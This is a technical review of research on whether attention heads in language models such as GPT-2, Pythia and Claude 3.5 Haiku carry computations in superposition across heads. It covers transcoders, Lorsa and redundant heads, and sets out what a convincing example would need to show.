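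A more direct test would build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original head. By the equivalence theorem, three different softmax heads can't do this exactly, so the test must allow a small error. Luger and colleagues would like to see such a split. They also don't know whether the line-width head shares any of its behaviours with other heads.

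### One behaviour that looks like many

Another head in the same model, an answer-selection head, shows why behaviours are hard to count. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct option and copies its label. But none of its strongest examples from ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified sentiment and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers, and each case involved a different set of features.

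Even so, the head seems to perform one operation in all of them. It looks for content that the model has marked as relevant and copies what the model stored there. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud with no clusters. Luger and colleagues also found that features for different kinds of relevant content are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but that the head's key matrix maps them close together. A small example shows how this can happen:

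$$f_1=(1,0),\quad f_2=(0,1),\quad W_K=(1,\ 1)\quad\Rightarrow\quad W_Kf_1=W_Kf_2=1 .$$

The two features are unrelated, but this head does not distinguish between them. When Luger and colleagues did the same analysis for the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour that needs many dimensions. They aren't fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

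If they are right, the 90% estimate for GPT-2 may be too high. A head that applies one general operation to many kinds of content could have ten top features that look unrelated, and Kissane and colleagues would have counted it as polysemantic. They acknowledge that they may have missed monosemantic heads because some patterns don't show up in a small sample of features.

Some heads fit neither description. Luger and colleagues studied one that mostly attends between places, people and teams. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But many examples from real text did not clearly fit this pattern, so it may be only part of what the head does.

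### Computations that several heads share

Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue a text with a fixed line width, which requires estimating how many characters are left in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces this estimate to a group of boundary heads. Each one attends to the previous newline when a certain number of characters are left, and this number differs between heads.

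The output of a boundary head varies almost entirely along one direction, so it can convey little more than a single number. That number rises and falls as the line fills up, so it can't identify every distance to the end of the line. One of the heads gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. A second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters left, and a third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of the three outputs distinguishes all the distances. The sum traces a curve in a two-dimensional subspace. When the researchers deleted this subspace, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline.

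Factual recall works by addition too. *Summing Up the Facts* studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries. If a subject head adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain", only "Italy" reaches 4. The subject heads' output doesn't depend on the question, so one of them promotes "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads, called mixed heads, do both jobs by attending to both parts of the prompt.

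Kamath and colleagues found a similar split between heads when Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether a statement was true. One group of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the two words fit together, while another attends from "red" to "banana" because those two don't. The same heads help check sums such as 18+5=23. Scaling up the output of a single head flipped the model's answer, and scaling up several heads had a stronger effect. Kamath and colleagues speculate that different heads may check different aspects of a statement.

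In all these examples, a researcher who looked at only one head would miss part of the computation. But we can describe each head's role and then explain how the roles add up. These cases are a reason to study heads in groups, but they don't require a new unit.

### Do learned units need several heads?

The main evidence for units that cross heads comes from replacement layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained two versions of multi-token transcoders. In the ordinary version, a unit can combine the attention patterns of any number of heads. In the restricted version, each unit keeps only one entry of its head loading vector. The restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. Their units also looked worse, and more often moved information between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues took this as a "moderate update" towards attention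 superposition.

The ordinary version can represent everything that the restricted version can, so it should do at least as well on any layer. We can also work out how large an advantage to expect. A unit that loads on $k$ heads does exactly the same as $k$ single-head units that share its reading and writing directions:

$$u\sum_j\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{k}c(h)\,A^h_{ij}\Big)f(j)=\sum_{h=1}^{k}\Big(c(h)\,u\sum_jA^h_{ij}\,f(j)\Big).$$

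The right-hand side has $k$ active units wherever the left-hand side has one. We would therefore see a ratio between two and four if a typical unit combined two to four heads, whatever the reason. Suppose one head detects whether the previous token was a negation, another does the same for the token before that, and both write along the same direction. Each head does one simple thing, but a transcoder can use one fewer active unit by merging them.

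The restriction also prevented units from subtracting the previous token's activation from the current one, because the loading vector includes a weight for the token's own position and each unit could have only one entry. Jermyn and colleagues often found units that do this subtraction. The restricted transcoders couldn't include such units, which could raise their error even in a layer without superposition.

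The drop in interpretability is harder to explain by flexibility alone. A single-head unit has its head's whole attention pattern, including the parts that serve the head's other functions. A unit that combines several heads can cancel some of these parts. We would expect this if the right pattern exists only as a combination of heads, as in superposition. It could also happen if several polysemantic heads share one function, since averaging their patterns would dilute everything they don't have in common.

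### Representations that cross layers

Jermyn and colleagues also found that, at the same error, a joint SAE for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active units as two separate SAEs. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there. They added together the active units of the two single-layer SAEs, and calculated their combined error as the sum of their normalised errors divided by $\sqrt2$. With the same number of active units, the joint SAE's normalised error was about 0.3 lower.

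Dividing by $\sqrt2$ is right if they normalised the squared error by the length of the vectors. If they normalised it by the squared length, the combined error of two similar layers is the average of their errors, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 makes the single-layer SAEs look 41% worse than they are.

Even if the factor of two is correct, it could mean only that both layers read the same properties from the residual stream. Value vectors also contain no information about where the heads attend, so the result can't show whether heads in the two layers work together.

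### How Lorsa units relate to the original heads

He and colleagues measured how many original heads each of their Lorsa units draws on in Pythia-160M. At a given position, let $o_h$ be the output of original head $h$ and $\ell_r$ the output of Lorsa unit $r$. They expressed each head's output in terms of the units' outputs:

$$o_h\approx\sum_r p_{hr}\,\ell_r .$$

The original layer and the Lorsa layer have almost the same total output, so for each unit the numbers $p_{hr}$ add up to about one over all heads. We can therefore read $p_{hr}$ as the share of unit $r$ that comes from head $h$. He and colleagues averaged the results over more than a million tokens and counted how many heads it takes to account for more than 90% of each unit:

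| Heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

According to the paper's main text, about 25% of units are spread across multiple heads. This figure matches the share that need three or more heads. Including units that need two brings the share to about half.

The 90% threshold makes some units look more spread out than they are. A unit that takes 84% from one head and 4% from each of four others needs three heads to pass the threshold, so it belongs to the 25%. Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. If a unit comes entirely from one head in some texts and entirely from another head in others, its average shares make it look like a combination of the two.

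The measure also counts redundant heads as sharing a unit. One Lorsa unit predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which perform induction. The two heads may each do half of a joint computation, or both may perform the same one.

He and colleagues also cite SAE features that receive contributions from several heads. These attributions are weaker evidence, because slice lengths depend on the basis inside each head, and several heads may write the same property independently.

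### Redundant heads

Several results suggest that models spread some behaviours over more heads than necessary. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" by induction. To stop it, Kamath and colleagues had to suppress the features for names of aunts and uncles in the key inputs of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop.

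In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave every pair of tokens in every head an on-off gate and fine-tuned the model to close as many gates as possible without exceeding a target loss. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between tokens, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. On texts of 64 tokens, that is fewer than ten connections per head. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Explaining 90% of the preference for the right answer on a task took up to four times fewer heads in the sparse models.

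A model can often perform the same task with fewer heads. This doesn't show that the extra heads in the original model were copies of each other, because fine-tuning may have moved work from one head to another.

Redundancy also affects which heads a researcher finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched five Pythia models for the connections between heads and MLP layers that the models use to copy a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The searches returned different connections for rare and common tokens, but the connections found for one frequency group generally helped with the others too. A core of connections shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different results.

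A search of this kind seems to return one of several sets of connections that would work. If two searches find different heads, that alone doesn't show that the model uses two mechanisms or that all of these heads contribute to one. But the method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied six small transformers that used different components for two rules, and found that the circuits differed in what they computed as well as in structure.

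Heads that look redundant sometimes do different things. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features of head 5.1 mostly involved longer matches, where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. They tested both heads on random tokens. With a match of one token, head 5.1's attention to the predicted continuation was below 0.3, while head 5.5's was about 0.7. With longer matches, head 5.1's attention rose above 0.7. In real texts with a longer match, they replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43.

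We can tell some of these cases apart by deleting one head and doubling another. The table applies this to two redundant heads, to the Colosseum example, and to the hand-built superposition example, in which both heads attend to "keep" when the current word is "on":

| | Both heads | Without head 2 | Head 1 doubled, without head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | track 4 | track 2 | track 4 |
| Additive | Italy 4, Rome 2, Spain 2 | Italy 2, Rome 2 | Italy 4, Rome 4 |
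| Superposed | track 4, mind 0, bay 0 | mind 3, track 2, bay −3 | mind 6, track 4, bay −6 |

Doubling restores the original output only if the heads are redundant. It doesn't distinguish additive heads from superposed ones, because in both cases the model can't pick out the right word without the missing head. Telling those two apart requires knowing what else the heads do.

### Units that the method has split

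Methods whose units each write along a single direction can divide one behaviour among many units, as they do with copying. Transcoders, Lorsa and attention-output SAEs would probably split the answer-selection head's behaviour by topic, if that head has only one behaviour.

Luger and colleagues suspect that heads of dimension one can't approximate every real head, however many we add together. Larger units would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how large they should be. Luger and colleagues think most attentional features might need only two to six dimensions, and researchers have interpreted features of that size before. But some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

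### No confirmed example

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues summarised their results as "significant evidence of attention superposition". In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attentional features were spread across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Luger, Jermyn and Joshua Batson co-wrote both papers.

The two statements concern different kinds of evidence. In 2025, the team found that units work better on average when they can use several heads. They presented this as preliminary work, to be treated like remarks at a lab meeting, and used "superposition" for any feature spread across heads. In 2026, they asked for one specific behaviour that a researcher could take apart and that becomes clear only when we look at a few heads together. The boundary heads don't meet this standard, since each of them makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues also doubt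 whether toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads.

A month earlier, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had reported strong evidence that attention to recent tokens is distributed across several heads in one layer of a small language model. This doesn't contradict Luger and colleagues either, because we can recognise head 1 of that layer as a previous-token head without looking at the others. The paper also uses the term "attention head superposition" only for layers that implement more computations than they have heads, and it doesn't claim that this layer does.

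### The case for heads

Lorsa's results can also be read as support for using heads as units. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, about half of Lorsa's units need only one head to pass the 90% threshold. If the units drew equally on all the heads in a layer, each would need 11.

Induction is the best example of a behaviour that individual heads mostly carry out on their own. He et al. measured how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, and the next highest, head 4.6, scored 0.89. In the transcoders of Jermyn et al., the units for induction could use any combination of heads but relied mainly on the known induction heads.

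Looser forms of induction can be just as clear. Luger and colleagues describe a head that helps with rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead of the token. Its OV circuit then copies what the head attends to, as in an ordinary induction head.

Another reason to keep heads as units, whatever behaviour we are studying, is that each has its own softmax, and no smaller part of the layer produces an attention pattern. A transcoder unit takes its attention pattern from the heads, so we still have to explain the heads. Where a head does several things, we can often look for smaller parts inside it, as *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* does, without involving other heads.

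However, the heads that researchers understand are not a random sample. Researchers study induction heads because these are easy to find and read. Luger and colleagues choose heads with extreme scores on some measure for the same reason. They found attention in the middle layers typically harder to read than in early ones, and a computation spread across several heads would be easy to overlook there.

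### What a convincing example would have to show

Luger and colleagues suggest looking for two kinds of behaviour. The first makes no sense in any single head but emerges from a few heads that attend between the same tokens. The second is spread across the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active. Studying only the strongest examples of each head would miss this second kind. Researchers have found a feature for Hebrew text spread across neurons in the same way.

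Researchers would next have to show experimentally that the model uses the proposed unit. They would remove only the unit's share of the weights from each head, because deleting whole heads also removes their other functions. The behaviour attributed to the unit should disappear while the heads' other behaviours remain. Researchers would need to run this test once with the other heads frozen and once with them free to respond, since those heads can compensate and hide the effect.

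Establishing superposition in the strict sense also requires showing that the layer performs more computations than it has heads. Counting those computations would involve finding the layer's other behaviours and merging units that are only fragments of one behaviour.

The computations should also interfere with each other in ways we can predict. On ordinary text, a real case should produce errors like the unwanted boost to "track" in the "keep" example. If a shortage of heads is the cause, the errors should shrink when we train the same model with more heads.

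Finally, we need to know how often a method reports units that cross heads when there are none. Researchers could apply the method to a layer where they know each computation has its own head, and compare the results with those from a language model. None of the studies of transcoders, Lorsa or attention-output SAEs described here reports such a comparison. A unit should also keep its function on texts other than those used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits on other texts and discovered that the different circuits did the same thing.
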